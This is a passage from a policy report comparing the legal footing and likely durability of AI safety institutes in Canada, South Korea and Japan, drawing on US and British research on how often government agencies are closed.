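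There is a reasonable case for keeping AIDA's powers with a minister. An order to withdraw a product can ruin a company, and a minister who issues one has to defend it in Parliament. AIDA also left so much to later regulations that whoever enforced it would have had to work closely with the officials writing them.

But ISED also promotes Canada's AI industry. In a guide to his proposed amendments, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) acknowledged critics' concerns that this created a conflict of interest and that the bill gave the minister too many powers. For example, a minister might have persuaded an AI company to invest in Canada and later had to decide whether to penalize it.

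Critics had many other complaints. Attard-Frost (2025), in *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, counts 137 witnesses and 113 written briefs in the committee's study. Many of them found the duties vague and too weak. She also writes that officials developed the bill mostly behind closed doors with selected industry representatives. The Canadian Labour Congress wanted the government to rethink the bill from the start, and the Assembly of First Nations warned that a lawsuit was likely because the government had not consulted First Nations. A group of organizations and researchers, in a paper published by OpenMedia, called AIDA "fundamentally broken" and asked Parliament to separate it from the privacy law.

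### What the 2023 amendments would have changed

In November 2023, Champagne sent the committee a full set of amendments. They listed seven kinds of high-impact use, from hiring to policing, and added duties for general-purpose AI systems. Before first releasing such a system, a company would have had to test its safeguards and have a qualified outsider assess whether the company had followed the rules. These changes brought AIDA much closer to the work of an AI safety body.

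They also gave the Commissioner powers that the minister did not have to delegate. The Commissioner could have required a company to hand over its internal policies on managing risk. The Commissioner could also have entered a company's offices, copied its data and tested its models if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken the law or was likely to. Neither the US center nor the British institute can do any of this without the company's consent.

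One amendment would have required the Commissioner to refuse the minister's request to audit a company if there were no reasonable grounds for it, and to explain the refusal in writing. This would have protected companies from a minister with a grudge, but it would not have helped a Commissioner whose minister wanted a company left alone.

Suppose the Commissioner had audited a developer and found that its safeguards against cyberattacks did not work. The Commissioner would have sent the developer the audit report and could have shared the findings with certain other regulators. But only the minister could have ordered the developer to fix or withdraw the system, or published details of the violation. The Commissioner would have been required to publish only an annual report on enforcement, and the amendment didn't specify how detailed it had to be.

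| | Commissioner, 2022 bill | Commissioner, with 2023 amendments | Privacy tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the post or body exist? | No | No | Yes |
| Who chooses the office-holder? | Minister | Minister | Cabinet, on the minister's recommendation |
| Term | None stated | None stated | Up to five years, renewable |
| Grounds needed for removal | None stated | None stated | Cause |
| Powers | Whatever the minister delegates | Own powers to audit companies and test models | Hears appeals and imposes penalties |
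| Duty to publish | None | Annual report | Decisions, with reasons |

The Commissioner would still have been part of ISED. The amendments would also have given the minister the Commissioner's powers whenever the post was vacant. A minister who found the Commissioner inconvenient could therefore have left the post vacant and taken over the audits, but would then also have had to write the annual report.

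### How the bill died

MPs approved the bill in principle on 24 April 2023, according to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022). The House of Commons industry committee then heard witnesses. It began voting on individual clauses only in April 2024 and never finished.

On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, who was about to step down, had the Governor General prorogue Parliament, which ends a session. Prorogation kills all pending bills, and a government that wants to revive one has to reintroduce it and start again (Blakes, 2025). Bill C-27 died this way after more than two and a half years in the Commons, before reaching the Senate and without MPs ever voting it down.

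Much of the delay had little to do with AI. The disputes described by Gowling WLG (2025), another law firm, are mostly about privacy, such as whether the bill should recognize it as a fundamental right. The tribunal was especially divisive because opposition parties feared it would slow enforcement and weaken the existing Privacy Commissioner. Opposition to the tribunal, the best-protected body in the bill, therefore helped prevent the creation of the least protected one. The committee discussed separating the AI and privacy parts of the bill but could not agree to do so.

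The Wire Report (2025) blames the bill's failure on partisan wrangling in committee and notes that a similar privacy bill had died when the 2021 election was called. In an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the lawyer Constantine Karbaliotis held all the parties responsible. Trudeau's Liberals had a minority in the Commons, so they could not outvote the opposition in committee.

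Attard-Frost puts more of the blame on AIDA itself and on a government that was slow to admit its mistakes. Her argument explains why so few people defended AIDA, but Gowling WLG's account better explains the delay. A well-drafted AI law in the same package could have failed too. Britain's planned AI bill had a similar problem once ministers tied it to the dispute over copyright.

Even if Parliament had passed the bill, Canada might not have had a Commissioner for some time. The cabinet would have decided when AIDA's provisions came into force, and the minister would then have had to designate someone.

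### An institute that needed no vote

Trudeau's government planned to have both the institute and the Commissioner. In April 2024 it announced a C$2.4 billion package for AI that included C$50 million to create the institute and C$5.1 million for the Commissioner's office. Only the office had to wait for Parliament to pass AIDA.

Champagne launched the institute at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, on 12 November 2024 (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). Mila (2024) wrote that the new body would draw on existing expertise. Hemmadi reported in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (2024) that it would test AI models and study the technology's risks.

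ISED is the institute's parent department, as it would have been the Commissioner's. Two established organizations do much of the research, which allowed the institute to start quickly. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, funds projects by outside academics, and the National Research Council, a government agency, works on the government's own priorities. Funding outside academics may also help protect publication, because they usually publish their own results. A minister who disliked the results could stop future grants but would struggle to suppress a finished paper. That protection would not extend to tests that government staff run on unreleased models.

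The end of the bill did not affect the institute's legal position, which had never depended on the bill. In March 2025 the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025) still listed the institute among the government's safety measures, along with a voluntary code of conduct that had 46 signatories. Companies could legally ignore both the institute and the code.

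Mark Carney replaced Trudeau as prime minister that month and won the election in April. He appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. Like most people in January, Attard-Frost had expected the Conservatives to win. Because the governing party did not change, the institute's survival is weaker evidence of durability than the survival of the American and British bodies.

Under Carney the institute has grown in importance. On 4 June 2026 he launched a national AI strategy, AI for All, and promised to expand the institute's ability "to conduct transparent evaluations of AI models" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). The strategy provides C$50 million for this, technical research and work on emerging risks, according to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*. The sum is the same as in 2024, so it may be the same money, though the word "expand" suggests new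 funding.

On 3 December Solomon announced another C$2 million for the institute's research on cyber defense, including the security of AI agents. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that the announcement came days after an apparent attack on a government export control system, which affected at least 4,600 people and organizations. Because no law fixes the institute's tasks, the minister can respond to such an event within a week, but he could also move the institute away from a subject that had become awkward.

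The government has put more money into safety research outside its own departments. In September, Canada and Germany announced up to $300 million for LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio to develop safer AI, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). Canada's share was $150 million, Solomon said in Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says*. That is three times what the strategy gives the institute. LawZero's staff do not answer to a minister, but they have no official role in checking companies' models.

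The institute's independence is untested. It is not known to have published a finding that the government disliked, and no minister is known to have blocked one. The promise of transparent evaluations is part of a government strategy, which the next minister can replace.

### The government's new bills

Carney's government does not plan to revive AIDA. According to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36*, it prefers to address AI risks through targeted legislation instead of a separate AI law. Bill C-34 would create a Digital Safety Commission and impose safety duties on social media platforms and chatbot services. Bill C-36, which Solomon introduced on 15 June 2026, is a new attempt at the privacy law. AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36* calls that bill's regulator the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, and BetaKit's *With update to Canada’s privacy laws, feds are building a “super-regulator”*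 describes plans for a single powerful body.

If both bills pass, Canada will have a statutory regulator for privacy and online services, including chatbots. The institute will still rest on a ministerial decision, because the government has not announced a statute for it. One advantage of this division over Bill C-27 is that another fight over privacy would not hold up the testing of AI models.

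As the government has described them, the new bills contain nothing like the 2023 proposal to let a Commissioner enter a developer's offices and test its models. When an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, Solomon, the AI minister, pointed to regulatory measures in the privacy legislation (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears*). Privacy rules can restrict what a chatbot company does with people's data, but they would do little about a model that can break into computer networks.

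Solomon and Carney have put more emphasis on an international "technology stability board" modeled on the body that monitors the global financial system. Solomon said the board would evaluate models before their release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. In December he still would not confirm that it would be created. The institute would be a natural Canadian partner for the board, but getting several governments to agree to it may take longer than passing an act of Parliament.

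### Was the statute worth waiting for?

The 2022 version of AIDA would have created a statutory office as dependent on a minister as a non-statutory one. Champagne could have left the Commissioner's post empty as easily as he could have closed the institute. But companies' duties and the power to enforce them would have remained in force for a later minister to use. In this respect AIDA resembled the EU's AI Act, which protects the Commission's powers better than it protects the AI Office.

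The 2023 amendments make the comparison less clear. A minister could still have replaced the Commissioner, but could not lawfully have forced an audit without grounds or abolished the annual report. The institute has neither protection. A statutory office's independence depends on details such as a fixed term and the right to publish findings. A few more sentences in the bill could have given the Commissioner both, much as the tribunal had.

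Canada's experience also suggests that a body that waits for a statute may never exist. Britain's government never introduced its bill, and the American bills to write the US center into law have failed to pass. But governments can set up a body by executive decision and give it some basis in law afterwards, as the EU and South Korea did. Canada could still do the same with its institute.

Comparing the bill with the institute is slightly unfair to the bill, which needed a majority at every stage in two chambers, while the institute only needed ministers not to close it. The institute also had an easier time because it required less of companies. It cannot demand a model or order a developer to withdraw one, and ministers cannot grant it those powers by announcement. Almost two years after the bill died, nobody in Canada does that part of the Commissioner's proposed job.

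## What do Korea's statutory institute and Japan's hosted institute add to the comparison?

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened by ministerial decision in 2024 and later gained a statutory basis, which Canada's institute still lacks. The Korean case therefore shows what a law adds to an existing body. Japan also passed an AI law, in 2025, but its institute still operates under a decision of several ministries, inside an agency that has its own statute.

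### A Korean institute ahead of its law

Science minister Lee Jong-ho announced the institute in May 2024, when South Korea was hosting an international summit on AI safety. According to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024), he planned to put it in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory. The ministry confirmed the plan on 18 October after a meeting of a government committee on communications policy, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. The institute, unlike the committee, had no basis in statute.

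Korea's AI safety institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, south of Seoul (The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024)). ETRI had lent it eight people. The plan was to have 18 by January and eventually about 30, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The newspaper listed the staff shortage as one drawback of making the institute an ETRI affiliate. It added that Britain's institute reportedly paid salaries of up to 200 million won a year, about $140,000, which made it easier to hire good people.

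The AI Framework Act was already before the National Assembly when the institute opened. A committee had approved a text merging 19 bills the day before, on 26 November, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024). A week later President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and on 14 December the Assembly impeached him. The Assembly still passed the act on 26 December with the agreement of both main parties, so the legislators who had impeached Yoon evidently did not object to the institute his government had just opened.

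### "May" or "shall" in Article 12

Article 12 of the act deals with the institute. The institute had opened a month before the vote, so the act can't literally have established it, although several English-language accounts, including ITIF's and the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describe it that way.

Other accounts are closer to what the article probably provides. In its December 2024 release, the Ministry of Science and ICT described Article 12 as a basis for *operating* the institute. *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, by the law firm DLA Piper, likewise says the science minister is responsible for operating it. The Stimson Center uses the phrase "establish, designate, or operate", in which "operate" seems to refer to the institute, because the act creates a national AI committee and has the minister designate an AI Policy Center. Together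 with the Vietnamese summary, which uses the word "may", these accounts suggest that the minister *may operate* the institute.

Here is how much would depend on that word:

| What the minister does | If the minister "may operate" the institute | If the minister "shall operate" it |
|---|---|---|
| Closes it | Lawful | Unlawful until the Assembly amends the act |
| Cuts it to five people | Lawful | Probably lawful, unless five people cannot do the work the act lists |
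| Moves it from ETRI to another host | Lawful, unless the act or a decree names ETRI | Same |
| Keeps it but tells it to work only on export promotion | Probably unlawful, because the act lists its functions | Same |
| Withholds an embarrassing finding | Lawful, unless the act requires publication | Same |

The choice of verb clearly matters only if the minister wants to close the institute. Any other protection would have to come from other parts of the article.

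The most useful of those parts is the list of functions, which includes research, standards work and international cooperation. Such a list normally binds a body for as long as it operates. If so, Korean law protects the institute's mandate better than its existence, because a minister could lawfully close the institute but could not lawfully convert it to unrelated work such as export promotion. The protection is loose, since the minister can still decide which functions get staff, and an institute that worked only on international cooperation would still be carrying out one of its statutory functions.

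Article 12 probably does little for the institute's budget because, according to the Vietnamese summary, both the institute and its funding are optional. ITIF reports that total government spending on AI was due to rise from 3.3 trillion won in 2025 to 10.1 trillion in 2026. The institute may well benefit, but a clause that only permits funding doesn't reserve a share for it.

The act leaves many details to an enforcement decree, which the president issues without a vote in the Assembly. The draft decree covers the institute's designation and operation, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the same release, the ministry promises a budget to help companies pay for certification and impact assessments but does not mention money for the institute. A later government could rewrite the decree's rules on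 how the institute works without amending Article 12.

### What the act changed in practice

After the act took effect on 22 January 2026, the institute remained part of ETRI, which still listed it among its laboratories and divisions that spring. The Stimson Center judged the government's preparations for the act insufficient overall, but the institute, at least, already existed.

The act did create more work that needs the institute's expertise. Article 32 applies to any company that trains a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the threshold in the draft decree. The company has to identify and reduce the model's risks, set up a system for responding to safety incidents, and send its results to the ministry (Future of Privacy Forum). Someone then has to judge whether the company's tests were adequate, and the institute is the obvious choice. Asia News Network's *South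 Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* goes further, reporting that the institute will "oversee" assessments of safety and trust.

"Oversee" is probably too strong, because the enforcement powers belong to the ministry. The institute can advise that a company's safeguards are inadequate, and the ministry can decide not to act. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so for now even the statutory duties depend on how strictly the executive wants to apply them.

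Korea's law is limited evidence about durability because the institute went through its only change of governing party before the act came into force. Yoon's opponent Lee Jae-myung became president in June 2025, seven months before the act took effect. The Assembly had already passed it, and closing an institute that was about to appear in the law would have been awkward for Lee. But he had no apparent wish to close it, since his own party had held the majority that passed the act.

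### The committee that Lee did change

Lee did want to change another body in the same act, the national AI committee, which advised the president and set AI policy across ministries. He had promised during his campaign to strengthen it and lead AI policy himself. On 4 September 2025 his government issued a presidential decree that renamed it the National AI Strategy Committee and added duties, including coordinating the ministries' AI programs and checking whether the ministries carried them out. The committee also grew from 45 to 50 members and from one vice-chair to three, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025).

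The Ministry of Science and ICT's January 2025 text of the act uses the committee's old name in Article 7, and its version of 20 January 2026 uses the new one. The Assembly therefore took less than five months to bring the statute into line with the president's decree. Lee needed the legislature to make this change, as Trump needs Congress to change the legal definition of AI, but the Assembly agreed quickly.

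When legislators revised the act, they kept the number and heading of the safety institute's article. They also added two articles on AI research institutes to the chapter on developing technology and industry. These research institutes are easy to confuse with the safety institute, so news reports that the amendments support "AI institutes" are not evidence that the safety institute gained anything.

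The committee's case suggests that in Korea a president with a friendly legislative majority can act first and have the statute amended afterward. The institute kept its place because nobody with the power to change it tried to. If Lee had wanted to give it a new name and new tasks, he could probably have got the amendment in the same few months.

### Japan's guest in a statutory agency

Japan's government opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, under Prime Minister Fumio Kishida. Several ministries jointly decided to create it and placed it in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that works on cybersecurity and runs the national examinations for IT engineers. That summer, 유, 노 and colleagues at a Korean software policy institute listed the Japanese institute with its British and American counterparts as partners that had agreed to cooperate on testing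 frameworks, exchanges of staff and information, and standards.

IPA is a separate legal person with a statute behind it, so abolishing IPA would take an act of the Diet, Japan's parliament. That protects the institute about as much as NIST's founding law protects the US center. To close the Japanese institute, a government would have to do roughly the following:

1. The ministries behind the institute agree to end it.
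2. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which supervises IPA, revises the agency's goals. It sets these for several years at a time.
3. IPA moves the staff to other work or sends them back to the ministries and companies that lent them.

The Diet would not vote on any of this. The multi-year goals might slow a minister down a little, and a reorganization would be easier to arrange when new goals were due.

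Having several ministries behind it may give Japan's institute some protection in practice. In South Korea, one minister is responsible for the institute and could decide alone to shrink it. In Japan, a ministry that wanted the institute to drop a subject might find that another ministry relied on the work. The same arrangement could also discourage the institute from publishing blunt reports, because they could offend more ministries. These are guesses based on the structure, and no reported dispute has tested them.

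### What the AI Promotion Act leaves out

Japan's Diet passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. Its official text, Japanese Law Translation's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025), has four chapters, on general principles, basic measures, a national AI plan and an AI Strategy Headquarters led by the prime minister. Neither the table of contents nor the purpose clause, which provides for the headquarters, mentions the AI Safety Institute.

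The act does cover some work the institute could do. Article 16 requires the state to study how people develop and use AI, analyze cases in which misuse has harmed people's rights, and advise companies based on its findings. But the duty falls on "the state", so the government could give the work to the institute, a ministry or an outside contractor, much as NIST could keep up its required AI tasks without the US center. Closing the institute would not breach Article 16 as long as somebody else did the work.

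The government is more likely to give the institute tasks through the national plan. The cabinet adopts the plan, so it can add to the institute's work without going back to the Diet. A later cabinet can remove that work in the same way.

The drafters could easily have added an article on the institute. The bill was already before the Diet, and Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba's coalition, which had no majority in the lower house, found opposition votes for it. It is unclear why they left the institute out. They may have seen no need, since it was already running. British ministers left their own institute without a statute for roughly the same reason. The act is also mild and contains no fines, so an institute with statutory powers to test models would have looked out of place in it.

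### The two institutes on durability

| Part | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Kept through a change of governing party; the law now permits the institute but probably doesn't require it | Kept through changes of prime minister within one party; no article of its own in the AI law |
| Mandate | Functions listed in Article 12; hard to replace without an amendment | Set by ministries, which can change it by agreement |
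| Capacity | Eight people at launch, about 30 planned; funding at the government's discretion | Depends on IPA and on what the ministries contribute |
| Independence | Untested; the science minister is responsible for its operation | Untested; several ministries have a say |

The Korean institute has a firmer mandate on paper than the Japanese one, and this is the only part of durability where its statute gives it a clear lead. Agreement among ministries would be enough for a Japanese cabinet to limit its institute to helping companies adopt AI, whereas a Korean minister who wanted the same change would have to ask the Assembly or fit it within the statute's existing list of tasks. However, the looser Japanese mandate makes it easier to add a task, such as testing AI systems already in use, which ITIF wants in South Korea.

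Neither country's institute has yet faced a hard political test. Ishiba replaced Kishida in October 2024 and Sanae Takaichi replaced Ishiba a year later, but all three led the Liberal Democratic Party, so Japan's record resembles Canada's more than Britain's. South Korea's handover was far more hostile, following an impeachment and an early election, but its institute survived because both parties had already agreed that they wanted one. Lee's term runs until 2030. Unless he turns against the institute himself, his successor will be the first president who could inherit Article 12 in force and oppose it.

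## Do agencies created by law live longer than agencies created by executives?

None of the six AI safety bodies has closed, so their histories can't show whether a statute would have kept one open. Political scientists have studied a much larger group, the more than 400 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997 and that were large enough to appear in its official directory. The government closed over half of them. In any given year, an agency created by statute was about half as likely to close as one created by executive action. Some of that gap probably arises because Congress passes statutes for bodies that already have supporters. If so, giving an existing body a statute would help it less than the comparison suggests.

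### From "immortal" agencies to a 59% closure rate

The first systematic count seemed to confirm the common belief that government agencies almost never close. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal*, Kaufman (1976) examined agencies inside the executive departments in 1923 and 1973 and found that only 27 of 421 had closed. He found no difference in survival between agencies created by statute and the rest.

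Lewis (2002) explains in *The Politics of Agency Termination* why Kaufman's count of closed agencies was too low. Kaufman sampled only agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed any that opened and closed between those years, such as one that lasted from 1935 to 1946. He also left out agencies outside the departments, which may close more often.

Lewis used the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory, to make a new list of 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He followed each agency until it closed or the period ended, and 251 closed. His article gives this share as 62%, apparently by mistake, since 251 out of 426 is 59%. *Bureaucratic Deaths*, in The Wilson Quarterly, gives the 59% figure.

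An agency that only changed its name, or moved intact to another department, still counted as alive. It counted as closed if it disappeared along with its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed together. The second kind of closure was common because the government rarely gives up a task. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining work to a new board in the Transportation Department.

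An agency's risk of closure was about 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office at its founding. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress as under divided government. With these and other conditions held constant, agencies created by statute still faced about half the risk of closure that other agencies did, which contradicts Kaufman's finding.

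### Turning a yearly risk into a ten-year chance

The "risk" in these results is the hazard rate, which is the probability that an agency closes in a given year if it has survived until then. Researchers prefer it to the average lifespan because many agencies were still open when the data ended. An agency founded in 1990 and still open in 1997 had lasted at least seven years, but its full lifespan was unknown. Researchers can include those seven years in the hazard rate without guessing when the agency would close.

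Lewis's data include 251 closures over roughly 6,500 years of agency life, so about 4% of existing agencies closed each year. Suppose agencies created by executive action have a yearly risk of 5% and statutory agencies 2.5%. These round numbers are consistent with his average because statutory agencies account for about half of those years. If the risk *h* stays the same every year, the chance of surviving ten years is (1 − *h*)<sup>10</sup>.

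| Created by | Yearly risk | Calculation | Chance of surviving ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive action | 5% | 0.95<sup>10</sup> | 60% |
| Statute | 2.5% | 0.975<sup>10</sup> | 78% |

If bodies created by executive action had a 5% risk of closing each year, about 90 of every 100 would remain after two years and 60 after ten. If statutes halved that yearly risk, about 78 would remain after ten years. That is 18 more, but 22 would still close.

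*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) reanalyzed the same data and found that an agency's risk of closing starts low, rises for some years and then falls. The reanalysis excluded agencies that were meant to be temporary, which left 398, of which 227 had closed.

Their explanation is that politicians need time to learn about an agency they have created. Agencies seldom make the news, and usually only when something has gone wrong. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so politicians wait until they have seen enough failures to be fairly sure. Agencies that avoid failures survive, so the average risk of closure falls.

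The rise and fall is better established than the timing of the peak. The peak comes at about five years in the raw data, but the article's conclusion gives a best estimate of twelve. Carpenter and Lewis did not test whether closures actually followed failures, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

### Presidential orders are weaker than departmental ones

"Executive action" covers several legal acts, and the agencies they create have different survival records. Howell and Lewis (2002), in *Agencies by Presidential Design*, sorted 425 agencies created between 1946 and 1995 by legal origin, with categories that included statutes, orders and reorganization plans. Under laws in force for most of that period, a president could send Congress a plan to create, merge or abolish agencies, and the plan took effect unless Congress objected in time.

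| Created by | Agencies | Average years lasted | Share with their own line in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 180 | 17.6 | 71% |
| Reorganization plan | 30 | 18.6 | 87% |
| Departmental order | 172 | 12.1 | 49% |
| Presidential order | 43 | 8.8 | 42% |

The averages are only a rough guide because they treat agencies that were still open as if they had just closed. Carpenter and Lewis corrected for this and allowed for size, war, unemployment and changes of party. Their estimates imply that, compared with agencies created by presidential order, the yearly risk was:

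- about 65% lower for agencies created by statute
- about 57% lower for agencies created by reorganization plan
- about 32% lower for agencies created by departmental order

The US center began with a departmental decision, so the most similar agencies in these data are those created by departmental order. Statutory agencies had roughly half that group's risk of termination. The center's history is consistent with the difference between departmental and executive orders, since it survived the revocation of Biden's executive order.

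These results are not independent of one another, because Lewis wrote or co-wrote every study that finds an advantage for statutes, and the studies use largely the same list of agencies. An error in how he recorded an agency's origin or closure could affect all of them, although he and Carpenter corrected a handful of entries for the later article.

### Harder to close, or less worth closing?

A statute might help an agency last because it is difficult to repeal. Lewis proposes a second reason in a later article. When Congress designs an agency, it often limits the president's influence over it. An agency with those limits will tend to make decisions that Congress can accept, so Congress has less reason to close it.

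Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, studied 423 agencies, 250 of which closed, and found that those created by statute tended to last longer. Four other protections were also associated with longer lives: exemption from reorganization plans, the ability to bypass the president's budget office, fixed terms for leaders, and rules that kept one party from filling all the seats on a board.

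Fixed terms and party-balancing rules matter most for Lewis's argument, because neither makes an agency harder to abolish. Yet agencies with fixed terms had about a 35% chance of surviving fifty years, compared with 25% for those without. Agencies with party-balancing rules were more than twice as likely to survive that long as those without them. Lewis concludes that Congress spares these agencies because it likes what they do.

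The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Lewis had no measure of what agencies decided, so he assumed that the protected ones stayed closer to Congress's wishes. The result for fixed terms is also statistically weak, and only 23 agencies had party-balancing rules.

The result for bypassing the budget office looks more impressive, but it probably overstates the benefit. About 60% of exempt agencies survive to fifty years, compared with about 20% of the rest. However, some agencies obtained the exemption after they were founded, and Lewis could not tell which. If an agency obtained it after twenty years, the comparison still counts those years as survival with the exemption.

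Lewis estimates that creation by statute alone, with the other protections counted separately, raises an agency's chance of surviving fifteen years by 10 to 15 percentage points. His estimate for fifty years is 20 to 30 points, but this is hard to reconcile with his main model, whose published coefficients allow a gap of at most about 14 points at any age. The fifteen-year figure is safer and more relevant to bodies that are two or three years old.

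Part of the advantage in the simpler comparison comes from other protections that legislators often put in the law that creates an agency. Howell and Lewis found that 31% of statutory agencies had leaders with fixed terms, while no agencies created by presidential or departmental order did. A law that only establishes a body may therefore protect it less than the halved risk suggests.

### Does the law protect an agency, or do its supporters?

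An ideal experiment would take pairs of identical agencies and randomly give one of each pair a statute. In practice, Congress passes a statute when enough members want the agency, and those members, their voters and the groups they listen to may go on to protect it. An agency with that support could last even if it had been created by executive decision.

Howell and Lewis argue that presidents often create agencies on their own when Congress would fund an agency but could not assemble the votes to create it. President Roosevelt, for example, created the Fair Employment Practices Commission by executive order to combat racial discrimination in defense industries. A bill to make the commission statutory and let it order employers to stop discriminating never left committee. Agencies created this way start with weaker support in Congress, so one would expect more of them to close, whatever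 their legal form.

Statutory agencies were also bigger. Among those with a budget line, the first request averaged, in 1992 dollars, $4.1 billion for agencies created by statute and $174 million for those created by presidential order. A large agency has more employees, contractors and beneficiaries who would protest if it closed.

Lewis tried to remove such differences in his 2004 models by controlling for an agency's size, whether it was meant to be temporary, whether it regulated companies or judged disputes, and whether government was divided when the agency was created. One version also controlled for the exact year of creation. Statutory agencies still lasted longer in every version, so the whole effect is unlikely to come from, say, presidents using orders for short-term jobs.

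But he could not measure how much support each agency had, which he says would have been the ideal control. Carpenter and Lewis mention the same gap. Filling it would require information about interest groups for more than 6,500 combined years of agency life.

Agencies created by departmental order faced about a third less risk of being closed than those created by presidential order, even though a president can have either kind closed without a vote in Congress. The difficulty of passing a law can't explain this difference, so other factors must affect how long agencies last. Agencies created by a department may do more routine work, or a new president may be less likely to notice them.

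Agencies created by reorganization plans, however, lasted about as long as those Congress established by statute. The president designed these agencies, but the plans had the force of law once they took effect. This suggests that legal form matters even when Congress does not do the drafting. The evidence is modest because there were only 30 such agencies and Congress had the chance to reject each of them.

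These findings are also hard to apply to the US center because the studies compare agencies by how they began. None isolates what happens when Congress gives a statutory basis to a body that has already existed for several years, which is what codification would do.

President Kennedy created the Peace Corps, the American overseas volunteer program, by executive order because congressional Republicans had rejected the idea as a "juvenile experiment". By the time Congress moved to give the agency a statute, it had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries. Howell and Lewis argue that Congress then had little choice but to keep funding it. The agency was already hard to close before it had its own statute, so the statute can't fully explain its later survival.

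Some of the effect is probably real, because a president who needs votes in Congress to close an agency will sometimes fail to get them, but nobody has measured how much. If half of the apparent benefit came from support that the agencies had anyway, a statute would lower the yearly risk in the earlier example from 5% to 3.75%, instead of to 2.5%. The chance of surviving ten years would then rise from 60% to 68%. That gain would still be worthwhile if a body's supporters could get the statute easily, but less so if they had to give up the body's independence or funding in exchange.

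### What British closures add

The American results depend on how hard it is to pass a law in Washington, so they don't automatically apply to Britain. Lewis cites an argument that formal legal structures protect a policy poorly in a two-party parliamentary system, and that politicians there do better to deliver benefits early, spread them widely and help the people who gain from them to organize. The British AI institute has done some of this without a statute by giving the companies it tests useful findings free of charge.

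Most statistical studies of agency closures use American data, judging by the literature review in Greasley and Hanretty (2016). British evidence is available on executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. A minister can usually close such an agency without an act of Parliament, so the evidence shows what endangers a body that lacks a statute, but not what a statute would add.

Politics mattered more than performance in whether agencies closed. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when those agencies were getting a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than those that met them, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that depended less on the annual budget were somewhat less likely to close.

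This is discouraging for anyone who expects good work to protect the AI institute. A previous government founded it, it gets a fair amount of press coverage, and it depends on public money. On this evidence, it should have been at some risk when Labour took office in 2024 and again when Burnham reorganized the government in 2026. Agreement between the parties, which the data do not directly measure, probably helped it survive both changes.

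Greasley and Hanretty also distinguish between ending an agency and ending a policy. Ministers can close an organisation and give its work to another, or keep the organisation and abandon the work. Abandoning the work is worse for people who care about AI testing, but a count of closures would not include it.

### What a count of closures misses

These studies measure only whether an agency still exists, which is one of the four parts of durability. Under Lewis's rules, the US center would count as surviving throughout, despite its new names and tasks, because it has never left NIST. The data would not include the halt in its published evaluations.

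The British institute is harder to classify. It got a new name and a narrower focus in 2025 and a new department in 2026. If all three changes had come at once, Lewis might have recorded the end of one body and the creation of another. Because they were spread over two years and the institute kept its work when it moved, it would probably count as a single body that survived.

Lewis accepts that the closure rate could be even higher if it included agencies whose missions had changed beyond recognition. Carpenter and Lewis considered agencies that still existed in law but had lost the money they needed to function, but left them out. They did so partly because they judged, without counting them, that such cases were rare and thought that deep cuts often came shortly before a formal closure.

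This omission probably makes statutes look better than they are. A president can close an agency created by executive order but can't abolish a statutory one, and so has more reason to weaken the statutory agency by other means. The weakened agency is then counted as evidence that statutes protect agencies, even if it no longer does much. The size of this bias depends on how often this happens, which can't be determined from a list of opening and closing dates.

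Adapting may not help an agency survive much either. In research on 142 independent American agencies, those that adapted on their own initiative were more likely to close. The cause could run in either direction, because an agency already in trouble has more reason to adapt. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that the US center's new names have made it safer.

### How far the findings apply to AI safety bodies

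Lewis's list leaves out educational and research institutions and offices too small to appear in the *Government Manual*, so it would exclude many AI safety bodies. It is unclear whether these bodies would last longer or less long than the agencies on the list. A small unit is easy to close because few people would lose their jobs, but closing it saves very little money, and fewer politicians know that it exists.

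The six AI safety bodies are still too new for their own survival to be useful evidence. By December 2026 they had existed for a combined total of about 16 years. If each had a 5% risk of closure per year, the chance that none would have closed is 0.95<sup>16</sup>, or 44%. At 2.5% per year it is 67%, so the survival of all six is unsurprising at either rate.

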